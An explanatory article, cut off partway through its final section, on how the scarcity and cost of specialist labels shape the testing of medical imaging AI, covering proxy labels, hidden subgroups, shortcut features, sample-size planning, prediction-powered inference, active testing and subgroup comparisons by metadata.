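# How scarce expert labels shape which AI failures are found in medicine and other expert fields

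## What it takes to check a model that does expert work

Diagnostic AI models take a medical image or record and return an answer that would otherwise come from a specialist. Checking a model means comparing its answers with the right ones, which often only a specialist can supply. For example, a chest X-ray model of the late 2010s scored well overall at finding pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The condition can kill an untreated patient and is usually harmless once treated, often with a chest drain, but one label covered both groups. Nobody could measure how well the model did on untreated patients until a radiologist labelled them separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) then reported that the model was much weaker on patients without a chest drain.

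By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, according to Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Lunde could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search relied on matching devices to registry entries and publications, so it may have missed some, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result. The count also leaves out much of the AI used in health care, because the FDA regulates only a subset of it as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Some products now look for many kinds of abnormality, and checking them requires correct answers for each kind. One that the FDA cleared in September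 2026 uses a foundation model (a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt) to mark suspected abnormalities anywhere in the chest, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

### Where the labels come from

Developers train a diagnostic model by collecting images, labelling each one ("pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax"), and adjusting the model until its scores match the labels. They hold some patients back for testing. For instance, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation, and 10% for the final test. It used the validation data to choose the score above which a case counts as positive. No patient appeared in more than one part, so a model could not pass the test by memorising patients.

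An *expert label* is a qualified specialist's judgement on one case, such as a scan, a slide or a legal answer, made to train or check a model. A collection of 100,000 images would need 100,000 of these judgements. The labels in the large public datasets came instead from reports that radiologists had already written while caring for patients. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled by software that matched keywords and spotted negations in the reports. *CheXpert* (2019) covers 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with 14 findings marked positive, negative or uncertain. Labels like these are *proxy labels*, cheaper substitutes for expert labels, as are another model's judgements on cases.

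The software can misread a report. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce one that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the labelling program marked as positive for pneumonia. Language models do better. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), GPT-5.4 relabelled 24,434 chest CT reports and agreed with the existing labels 96.4% of the time. Radiologist review of 97 general disagreements favoured GPT-5.4 in 72. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reported 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy in extracting labels for arm and shoulder X-rays. The researchers did not train a second model on human labels for comparison, so the harm from the remaining errors is unknown.

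Reading a report more accurately cannot recover what the radiologist left out. Radiologists write reports to answer a colleague's question about a patient, and may write little more than that nothing has changed since the last scan. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, looked at 50 images from each class of ChestX-ray14. The dataset's makers had checked their software against another collection of reports and estimated that 100% of its "enlarged heart" labels were correct. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, could see an enlarged heart in 70% of the images, even on a generous reading. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the figures were 99% and 80%. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that one reader working from images of reduced quality is not a final authority, but the gaps are wide.

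### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 cases

Every test needs a *reference standard*, which is whatever the testers take as the right answer, such as the judgment of an expert panel, a biopsy, a written report or a later outcome. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, recommends pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise allows the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) used the majority vote of five radiologists who looked at each X-ray. If the reference standard is wrong about a case, every measure below is also wrong about it.

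Suppose that 100 patients in 1,000 have a condition, and that a model gives these results:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the case | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases, 100 of which have a condition, and flags 90 of those 100 along with 90 of the other 900. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the model doesn't flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 50%. *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, here 90%, the same as for a model that never flagged anyone.

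These figures all depend on where the developers set the cut-off, but *AUC* (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 90 × 810 = 72,900 of them, the sick patient is above the cut-off and the healthy one is below, so the model ranks them correctly. In 10 × 90 = 900, it ranks them the wrong way round. In the other 16,200 pairs, both patients are on the same side of the cut-off, and their order depends on the exact scores. The AUC is therefore between 0.81 and 0.99.

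### What an average leaves out

An average over several conditions can point a buyer to the wrong model. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, put 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven X-ray findings to five open models that take an image and answer in words. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 69.8%, compared with 62.0% for Lingshu. But Lingshu found 67% of the 432 cases of collapsed lung, while MedGemma found 38%. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none. Their overall accuracies were 53% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%, so a buyer could tell from the averages that they were weak, but not which diagnosis they missed entirely. The labels in this test, from ChestX-ray14, came from reports, so Kale and Bajwa repeated it on a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed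 lung. Lingshu found 86%, MedGemma found 47%, and the other two again found none of 432.

A label for collapsed lung already existed there, so the results could be split by it without extra labelling. The harder problem is a *hidden subgroup*, a set of cases within one label that nobody has labelled separately and on which the model may do worse. This effect is known as hidden stratification. In the table above, 80 of the 100 patients might have an obvious form of the condition and 20 a subtle one. If the model finds 79 of the 80 and 11 of the 20, its sensitivity is still 90% overall but 55% for the subtle form. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured a milder version in a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall and 90.0% on subtle fractures. They could find this difference because a radiologist had labelled the type of each fracture.

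Results can be split without a specialist by using *metadata*, which are facts stored with a case without expert reading, such as the hospital, the scanner, or the patient's age and sex. This is the standard way to look for systematic failures in medical AI, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it cannot find a failure tied to a factor nobody recorded.

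### Why a test on the same source can mislead

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the condition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) gives hospital markers, differences in image resolution and patient demographics as examples. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image, a model can score well by responding to the mark. When the test images come from the same hospital, the mark predicts the label there too, and the model scores as high as it would by genuine diagnosis. Faulty labels have a similar effect. A model that has learned to reproduce the labelling software's mistakes is marked correct whenever the test labels contain the same mistakes, which is why Oakden-Rayner wanted a separate, expert-labelled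 test set for every public dataset.

Testing a model on images from other datasets can reveal failures that a test on the original dataset misses. Rafferty and Rajan trained a standard image classifier on ChestX-ray14 and got an AUC of 0.921 on held-out patients. The same classifier scored 0.723 on a Spanish dataset and 0.516 on CheXpert, barely better than guessing. They then trained another classifier to identify which of four datasets an X-ray came from, and its overall sensitivity was 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The images in each dataset evidently have distinguishing features that a diagnostic model could exploit. This does not prove that their diagnostic model did so, because the datasets also differ in their patients and in how their makers defined the labels, and either difference could lower the scores.

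Developers can also create a shortcut by accident. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), a model trained on one breast-screening collection had an AUC of 0.737 on that collection. The AUC fell to 0.620 when the researchers added only abnormal scans from two other sources to the training data. Because every added scan was abnormal, the model could get those labels right in training just by recognising the source.

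*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports a cruder fault in a brain-tumour dataset, where more than a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training folder. The models' accuracy on those test images ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%, too close to rank them. Differences emerged only on outside images, after the researchers had removed duplicates from them.

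### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes three activities. *Evaluation* confirms, before or at deployment, that the model performs as expected. An *audit* is a structured, periodic check of the model's outputs against a reference standard. *Monitoring* is continuous or routine observation of a model in use. It can be done without a reference standard, by tracking measures such as how often the model flags a case.

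The company Qure.ai's test of its collapsed-lung software, which the FDA cleared in August 2023, shows what an evaluation looks like. The software moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung up the radiologist's list. Qure.ai tested it on 613 X-rays from US hospitals that had supplied none of the training data, using three experienced chest radiologists as the reference standard. The software flagged 190 of the 201 X-rays with a collapsed lung (sensitivity 94.5%) and did not flag 397 of the 412 without one (specificity 96.4%). The AUC was 0.989 overall and above 0.98 for men, for women and in every age group.

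A buyer should expect a smaller share of correct flags on a ward, where collapsed lungs are rarer than in the test set. A third of the test scans showed a collapsed lung, and 190 of 205 flags were right, a positive predictive value of 93%. If 20 of 1,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 19 correct flags and 36 false ones, so about 35% of flags would be right.

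A hospital can audit a model on its own patients. In the simplest audit that the Royal College of Radiologists describes, staff review the image and report for every X-ray that the model flagged over some period. This gives the model's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity, because nobody reviews the X-rays that the model didn't flag.

Monitoring takes even less expert work and catches different failures. At one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of studies that the AI tool flagged, to nearly half. Staff could see that something had gone wrong without any expert labels. But the share flagged would barely change if the tool slowly became less sensitive to one rare kind of tumour.

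### Who can look, and at what

The maker of a model has the model, its own training and test images, and every prediction on those images. It runs the evaluation that goes to the regulator, and UK law requires it to monitor the product after sale. But it knows much less about its customers' patients. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that privacy and access rules may prevent suppliers from getting data such as ethnicity, which they need to check accuracy for different patient groups.

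Hospitals hold most of what the maker lacks: the images of their own patients, the predictions, the radiologists' reports and, in time, the biopsies and outcomes. They can audit and monitor a product, and they can evaluate it before relying on it by running it in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from clinicians. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) observe in *The medical algorithmic audit* that users cannot alter the model and can rarely inspect its code, but argue that sending it new cases and recording the answers brings most of the same benefit. However, hospitals tend to lack the right answer for each case, because nobody routinely collects it in live use, so auditors rely on weaker evidence such as incident registers and user feedback.

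A regulator relies largely on what others send it: the maker's test results before sale, and incident reports afterwards. In the UK, incident reports go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. They exist only where somebody has already noticed an error.

Outside researchers can use public datasets, which contain images, proxy labels, some metadata and sometimes the reports (the reports behind ChestX-ray14 are not public). They can test any open model on these datasets without asking permission, as Kale and Bajwa did. To check a commercial product in daily use, they depend on the maker or the hospital for both predictions and outcomes.

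Access and cost both affect which failures become known. Comparing a model's performance on men and women takes only a spreadsheet column recording sex, while comparing its performance on subtle and obvious fractures requires a radiologist to label them first. If the published failures fall mostly along lines of sex, age and hospital, models may really fail along those lines, or researchers may have looked there because the labels were free. The most informative cases for telling these explanations apart are those in which someone paid for expert labels and looked for failures along lines the metadata didn't cover.

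## Work out how many expert labels a check needs

To repeat Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' check on its own patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, a hospital would first have to decide how many films its radiologists should read. That number depends far more on how rare those patients are than on how many films the hospital has.

### From a margin of error to a number of films

Suppose the model finds about 70% of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and the hospital wants to know this figure to within 10 percentage points. The model either finds or misses each case, so the share found in a sample of n cases varies around the true share p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Setting 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n) equal to 0.10 gives n ≈ 80.7, so the hospital needs 81 cases.

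Whoever runs the check does not know in advance which films show a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain. Suppose 3% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung and a fifth of those patients have no drain. Then 6 films in 1,000 belong to this subgroup, and a random sample needs 81/0.006 = 13,500 films to contain 81 of them on average. Three radiologists who each spend a minute on every film would need 675 hours in total.

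Radiologists can read fewer films if software first picks out the ones whose existing reports mention a collapsed lung. A fifth of these patients have no drain, so 405 films are enough, and three readers need about 20 hours to read them.

| Films that the radiologists read | Margin of error | Films | Hours for three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | ±10 points | 13,500 | 675 |
| Random sample | ±5 points | about 53,800 | about 2,690 |
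| Reports mention a collapsed lung | ±10 points | 405 | about 20 |
| Reports mention a collapsed lung | ±5 points | 1,615 | about 81 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the work in both cases, because n sits under a square root.

Checking only reported cases leaves out every collapsed lung that the reporting radiologist missed or didn't mention, and these are likely to be harder for the model to detect too. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and no drain, and the reports mention 80 of them. If the model detects 64 of those 80 but only 6 of the other 20, its true sensitivity is 70%, while the check on reported cases gives 80%. Having experts read more reported cases would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

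The hospital could also have its radiologists read a sample of films whose reports mention no collapsed lung. If they find no missed cases, the *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if they find none in 300 films, the error rate could still be 1%. If the hospital holds 100,000 films and the reports mention a collapsed lung on 3,000, a 1% error rate among the other 97,000 would mean 970 missed cases, nearly a third as many as were reported. By the same rule, a model that finds all 81 cases in the subgroup could still be missing 3.7% of such patients.

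Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, advise developers to choose the width of the confidence interval first and calculate the sample size from it, as above. They add that every subset of interest must be large enough on its own, since the larger subsets dominate an overall average. One slide can count towards several subsets, such as an age group and a scanner type, so the total number of slides can be smaller than the sum of the subset sizes. The rarest subset usually determines how many labels are needed.

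Earlier tests often fell short of this. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018) used 420 films, selected so that each of 14 findings had at least 50 cases according to the existing labels. Three specialists set the reference standard by majority vote, and nine other doctors read the same films for comparison, for a total of 5,040 readings. With 50 cases, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points. For a subgroup that makes up a fifth of those cases, the margin is 28 points.

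### What expert labels have cost

A minute per film is a reasonable assumption, but published times vary widely with the task. For *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, published in 2020, readers only had to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. They labelled 1,344 in 2.3 hours on average, or about six seconds each. Drawing outlines takes longer. For *On the construction of a large-scale database*, nuclear medicine doctors outlined areas of poor blood flow on 1,500 lung scans, spending an average of 3.5 minutes per case and 82.5 hours in total. Half of the cases took 1.7 minutes or less, so a minority of difficult scans took much of the time.

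That project was limited by the supply of suitable experts as well as by the hours needed. It recruited eight fellows (doctors in specialist training) but dropped five because their annotations were unsatisfactory or their schedules did not allow them to continue, and money alone would not have replaced them quickly.

Few projects publish what they paid for labels. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, timed eight radiologists, five of them residents, as they filled in a 14-field form from written CT reports. Each report took about 40 seconds and cost €0.42. One reader would need 32.8 hours on average to label all 2,923 reports, which would cost about €1,230 in wages, or roughly €37 an hour. At that hourly rate, the random sample of 13,500 films would cost about €25,000 and the 405 preselected films about €760. Both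 figures are low for a panel of senior specialists because they are based on German public-sector wages, mostly for junior doctors.

Language models alone labelled the same set of reports for an average of €2.60 and got every field right in 85.1% of them, against 95.0% for the radiologists. A combination of fixed rules and a language model reached 98.5% for €0.40. That accuracy is probably too high, because the reference standard kept the rules' output wherever the rules had raised no problem, so the combined system was partly marked against its own output. The price gap is still clear. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that labelling 4,200 radiology reports would take 63 to 126 hours of human work, or cost $76.40 with GPT-5.3. These savings apply only to reading reports, not images.

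### Why disagreement multiplies the readers

Specialists often disagree about the same image, and a check that relies on one reader counts that reader's mistakes as the model's. If each reader is wrong about one image in ten and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three readers is wrong about 2.8% of images. If each reader is wrong about one image in five, the majority of three is wrong about 10.4%, and it takes nine readers to bring the figure below 3%. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because the same images are hard for everyone, so extra readers help less than this.

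Rare conditions make the problem worse. Of the 13,500 random films, 405 show a collapsed lung and 13,095 do not. A single reader who wrongly saw a collapse on 1% of the other films would add about 131 false cases to the 405 real ones. Many of the model's correct readings of those films would then count as missed cases.

Researchers usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two readers who each marked a random 10% of films as abnormal would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, so two such readers who agreed on 90% of films would score (90 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.44. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the 2020 normal-or-abnormal test, kappa was 0.90. When three radiologists marked seven specific findings on 1,000 films for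 *MarkIt*, an annotation platform, raw agreement was 90% but kappa was only 0.63. A single reader's label is less reliable on finer questions, and hidden subgroups mostly involve fine distinctions.

The largest recent example is a Radiological Society of North America benchmark, described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026). The team began with 13,735 chest X-rays and their reports. Language models extracted 12 kinds of finding from the reports, and the team used these proxy labels to choose 1,000 X-rays that covered all 12. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then checked the suggested labels against the X-rays without seeing the reports. Three radiologists reviewed each X-ray, and at least two of the three fully accepted the labels on 381. The team kept 200 of these, favouring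 rare findings and X-rays with several findings. It published 100 and kept the other 100 secret for independent tests.

About 3,000 expert readings produced 381 usable films, nearly eight readings for each. The majority rejected the suggested labels on 619 films. The share of labels that were wrong could be lower than 61.9%, because a radiologist who doubted one finding out of three had to withhold full agreement, and the team later counted "agree mostly" as disagreement. Still, the result is a warning against using labels extracted from reports without checking them against the images.

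Kappa was 0.622 for the overall verdicts and 0.484 for airspace opacity, a hazy area that can indicate pneumonia among other things. For most other findings it was about 0.75 or higher. Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included the radiologist's own vote, which raises the figures. Keeping only films on which two experts fully agreed also removed many of the ambiguous ones, where a model is most likely to fail, and kappa does not measure that loss. Although the team favoured rare findings, hiatal hernia and enlarged lymph nodes each appeared in fewer than ten films, and a model that found nine out of nine could still be missing more than a quarter of such cases.

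For pathology, Homeyer and colleagues recommend that several observers from different hospitals label each slide and meet to resolve disagreements, and that test makers record any that remain. This keeps the hard cases in the test set but takes even more specialist time.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many proxy labels with a few expert labels. For example, a hospital might want to know how often a model's answers are right on 10,000 films. It gives each answer a proxy score of 1 if the answer matches the label extracted from the film's report, and 0 otherwise. The average proxy score is 85%. Radiologists then label 200 randomly chosen films. On these, the proxy score averages 84%, but the model's answers match the radiologists' labels only 79% of the time. The proxy score therefore overstates accuracy by about 5 points, and the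 corrected estimate for all the films is 85 − 5 = 80%.

In general, with N cheap scores and n expert labels,

estimate = (average proxy score on the N cases) + (average of true score minus proxy score on the n cases).

The proxy's average error appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels, however bad the proxy is. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

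A poor proxy can still make the estimate less precise. The remedy is to multiply the proxy scores by a weight w. If N is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the expert-labelled cases, and it is proportional to

Var(true − w × proxy) = Var(true) − 2w × Cov(true, proxy) + w² × Var(proxy).

This variance is smallest when w = Cov(true, proxy)/Var(proxy). Its value is then Var(true) × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy scores and the true scores. Since the variance of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, using the proxies reduces variance as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by 1/(1 − r²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) call this multiple the *sample efficiency factor* in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They prove that no unbiased method can achieve a larger factor when both scores are right-or-wrong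 and the expert-labelled cases are a random sample.

| Correlation r | Sample efficiency factor | Expert labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns this into a planning rule that multiplies the number of labels from the usual calculation by 1 − r². The 81 cases from the first example would become about 41 at r = 0.7 and about 16 at r = 0.9. But the hospital would need a proxy for the missing drain as well as for the collapsed lung. Otherwise the proxy scores would describe all patients with a collapsed lung, and no weight could make them informative about the untreated ones.

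A high rate of agreement does not guarantee a high r. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the truth on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of answers. Its pass rate also matches the model's accuracy. But its correlation with the truth is zero, so it saves no expert labels. This is easy to miss when a vendor or researcher reports only that an automatic judge "agrees with experts 90% of the time".

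The formula also assumes that the best weight is known, but testers must estimate it from the same few expert labels. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for scores that follow a bell curve, the method beats expert labels alone only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102. Using the same labels to set the weight and to compute the result also biases the estimate and can make its confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in half fixes this but raises the threshold at 20 labels to 0.35. So when labels are very scarce, a good proxy is still worth having, but a weak one can make the estimate worse.

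Two recent variants try to get more from imperfect judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the judge misses real failures and how often it raises false alarms, and restricts both rates to ranges that are plausible given the expert labels. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The largest gains came with the fewest labels. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers health systems that have several proxies of different price and quality. Its method chooses which proxies to use for each case and when to pay a clinician to review the chart.

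### Choosing which cases to label

*Active testing* saves labels in another way, by sending experts the cases most informative about the model's error rate. For example, if 90% of the cases in a pool are easy and 10% are hard, a model that gets 1% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones wrong has an overall error rate of 4.9%. Estimating that rate from 100 randomly chosen labels gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, much of it because the number of hard cases in the sample varies by chance.

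The testers can remove that luck by drawing exactly 90 easy and 10 hard cases, which gives an estimate as precise as about 140 random labels would. Drawing 65 easy and 35 hard cases instead matches the precision of about 240 random labels, because the results vary more among the hard cases. This split follows *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The testers then multiply the easy error rate by 0.9 and the hard one by 0.1 before adding them, so that the extra hard cases do not distort the total.

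Nobody knows which cases are hard before labelling them, so active testing uses a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict this. In one common version, testers draw cases one at a time, with a higher probability where the surrogate predicts a larger error, and weight each case to correct for its chance of selection. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and does not need retraining as labels come in, which keeps the computation manageable for large models.

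Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, extended it to models that write out their answers. Their surrogate answers each question ten times, and the more the answers differ in meaning, the harder the question probably is. The method sorts questions into five groups by how much the answers differ and allocates labels accordingly. On a cleaned version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 labels on randomly chosen questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels matched 30 random ones. Across four tests, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%, with an average of 22.9%. This is useful but much smaller than the reduction from 240 labels to 100 in the example, where the testers knew exactly which cases were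 hard.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with prediction-powered inference. The method subtracts the error that a proxy label would imply from the true error of each selected case, then adds back the average of that implied error over the whole pool. With the best weight, the variance of active testing is multiplied by a further 1 − r², where r is now the correlation between the two weighted estimates. The proxy also changes which cases are worth labelling. A clear model failure is no longer informative if the proxy already shows it, so experts are given cases where the proxy is likely to be wrong.

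Among these studies, Ma and Candès (2026) achieved the largest reduction in the number of labels needed for a medical task, in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. They took 19,596 CheXpert X-rays with a known label for enlarged heart, hid the labels, and tried to estimate how much more common the condition was in patients aged 40 or over. Their method, OPAL, learns from the data how strongly a classifier's uncertainty should raise the chance that a film goes to a radiologist. With labels for 10% to 20% of the films, it was as precise as random sampling with nearly three times as many labels. It probably helped that the classifier had been developed on CheXpert, and that the hidden labels stood in for new expert readings, so reader disagreement did not affect the result.

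In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed fully labelled human evaluations of language models. Their simplest method sorted answers into ten bins by an automatic judge's score, drew labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human verdicts. On three collections of human preferences, sampling without the bins gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher. Because the bins had already used most of the information in the judge's scores, adding even the best possible linear correction with those scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

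Across 19 question-answering systems, giving some bins more labels than others cut the squared error by as much as 49.5% for some systems and raised it by as much as 71.7% for others. In the worst case, the judge had given nearly perfect scores to a group of answers, so the method reduced that group's share from 25 labels to five. Human raters had accepted only 77% of those answers. When a first round of labels guided the second, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 88% to 94% of trials. A hospital with one chance to use its radiologists' time would do well to start with the simple bins.

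### The factor-of-two limit

When the proxy is another AI model acting as a judge, the savings have a hard limit, which Dorner and colleagues prove for right-or-wrong scores. Let b be the share of the tested model's answers that are correct, and let a be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then r² is at most one half, and the sample efficiency factor is at most 2. On yes-or-no questions, a is the judge's own accuracy, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many verdicts it gives.

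For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts, the judge does best when it catches all 10 wrong answers and falsely flags 10 right ones. Half of its 20 flags are then false, r² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. If it misses five wrong answers and falsely flags five right ones, the factor drops to 1.25. If its 10 mistakes are to pass all 10 wrong answers, it flags nothing and is useless. If the model and the judge stay equally accurate as both approach perfection, the best-case factor rises towards 2 but never exceeds it, because the judge still makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find.

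Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for 2024 models. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' replies to the same prompt, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but did not reach it. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5 points less accurate, but not for models of similar or greater strength. These models are old now, but the theorem does not depend on them, and better judges help only if they improve relative to the models under test.

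A judge that is more accurate than the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number by a factor of up to 4. A judge may be more accurate because some answers are much easier to check than to produce, or because it has information that an image model lacks, such as the written report. The theorem also assumes that testers choose the expert-labelled cases at random. Sorting the cases into groups first can in principle reduce the number of labels beyond the theorem's limit, but it rarely did so by much in Dorner and colleagues' experiments with strong models. The limit also applies to human proxies. If a hospital used trainees' readings to reduce specialists' work, and the trainees were less accurate than the model, their readings could at most halve that work.

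### Why a precise average can still hide a subgroup

All these methods narrow the margin of error around the chosen measure. A more precise estimate of overall sensitivity does not show how the misses are divided between patients with and without a drain. A model that misses 5% of cases may be missing every patient in a group that makes up 5% of all cases.

Ma and Candès similarly point out that a classifier used to produce proxy labels can be accurate overall and still err more often in one age group, which distorts comparisons between age groups. They could correct for this because each patient's age was on record. The same correction can't be made for drains if the reports list only "pneumothorax" and not whether the patient had a drain.

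Using fewer expert labels can make an unnamed subgroup harder to notice. Among 1,000 random films, about six show a collapsed lung without a drain. If a good proxy reduces the expert readings to 190, the radiologists will see about one of these. The estimate of the average is as precise as before, but a radiologist is much less likely to come across several similar misses and wonder what they have in common.

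With active testing, the experts will see more of the subgroup's films if the surrogate is uncertain about them, but fewer if both models are confidently wrong, perhaps because both rely on the drain. The overrated answers in the test by Liu, Zou and colleagues lost most of their labels in a similar way. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen cases limits the damage to the estimate, but a handful of these cases is unlikely to reveal the pattern.

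Once someone suspects that the drain matters, three radiologists can check by marking whether it is present on 405 preselected films. This takes about 20 hours of reading and gives the sensitivity for untreated patients to within 10 points. Until then, the same films give a single figure for collapsed lung, which looks reassuringly precise but doesn't separate treated from untreated patients.

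## Split the results by facts already on record

The cheapest check is to compare a model's error rates between groups defined by metadata such as hospital, scanner, sex or race. It needs no new expert labels, because the tester uses answers the model has already given and labels that already exist for those cases. Researchers found several of the best-known weaknesses of medical AI using such metadata between 2018 and 2022.

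### How to run the comparison

The data fit in a spreadsheet with one row per case. The tester applies the same cut-off to every patient, as a hospital would, and works out sensitivity, specificity and AUC separately for each hospital, each sex and so on. Suppose that 400 men and 400 women in a test set have a collapsed lung. Some were too ill to leave the ward, so staff X-rayed them with a portable machine. The model finds these cases:

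| | Fixed machine | Portable machine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 270 of 300 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Women | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

The gap between men and women is 5 points, which could be due to chance because the margin of error is 5.3 points. The margin of error for a difference between two shares is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 40 men and 40 women, the margin would be about 17 points.

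Groups shrink quickly when testers combine columns. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had data on two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic groups and three types of insurance. Combining all four columns would give 180 groups. They combined only two attributes at a time and left out groups with 15 or fewer members. Even with that cutoff, a sensitivity of 70% measured on 16 patients has a margin of error of 22 percentage points.

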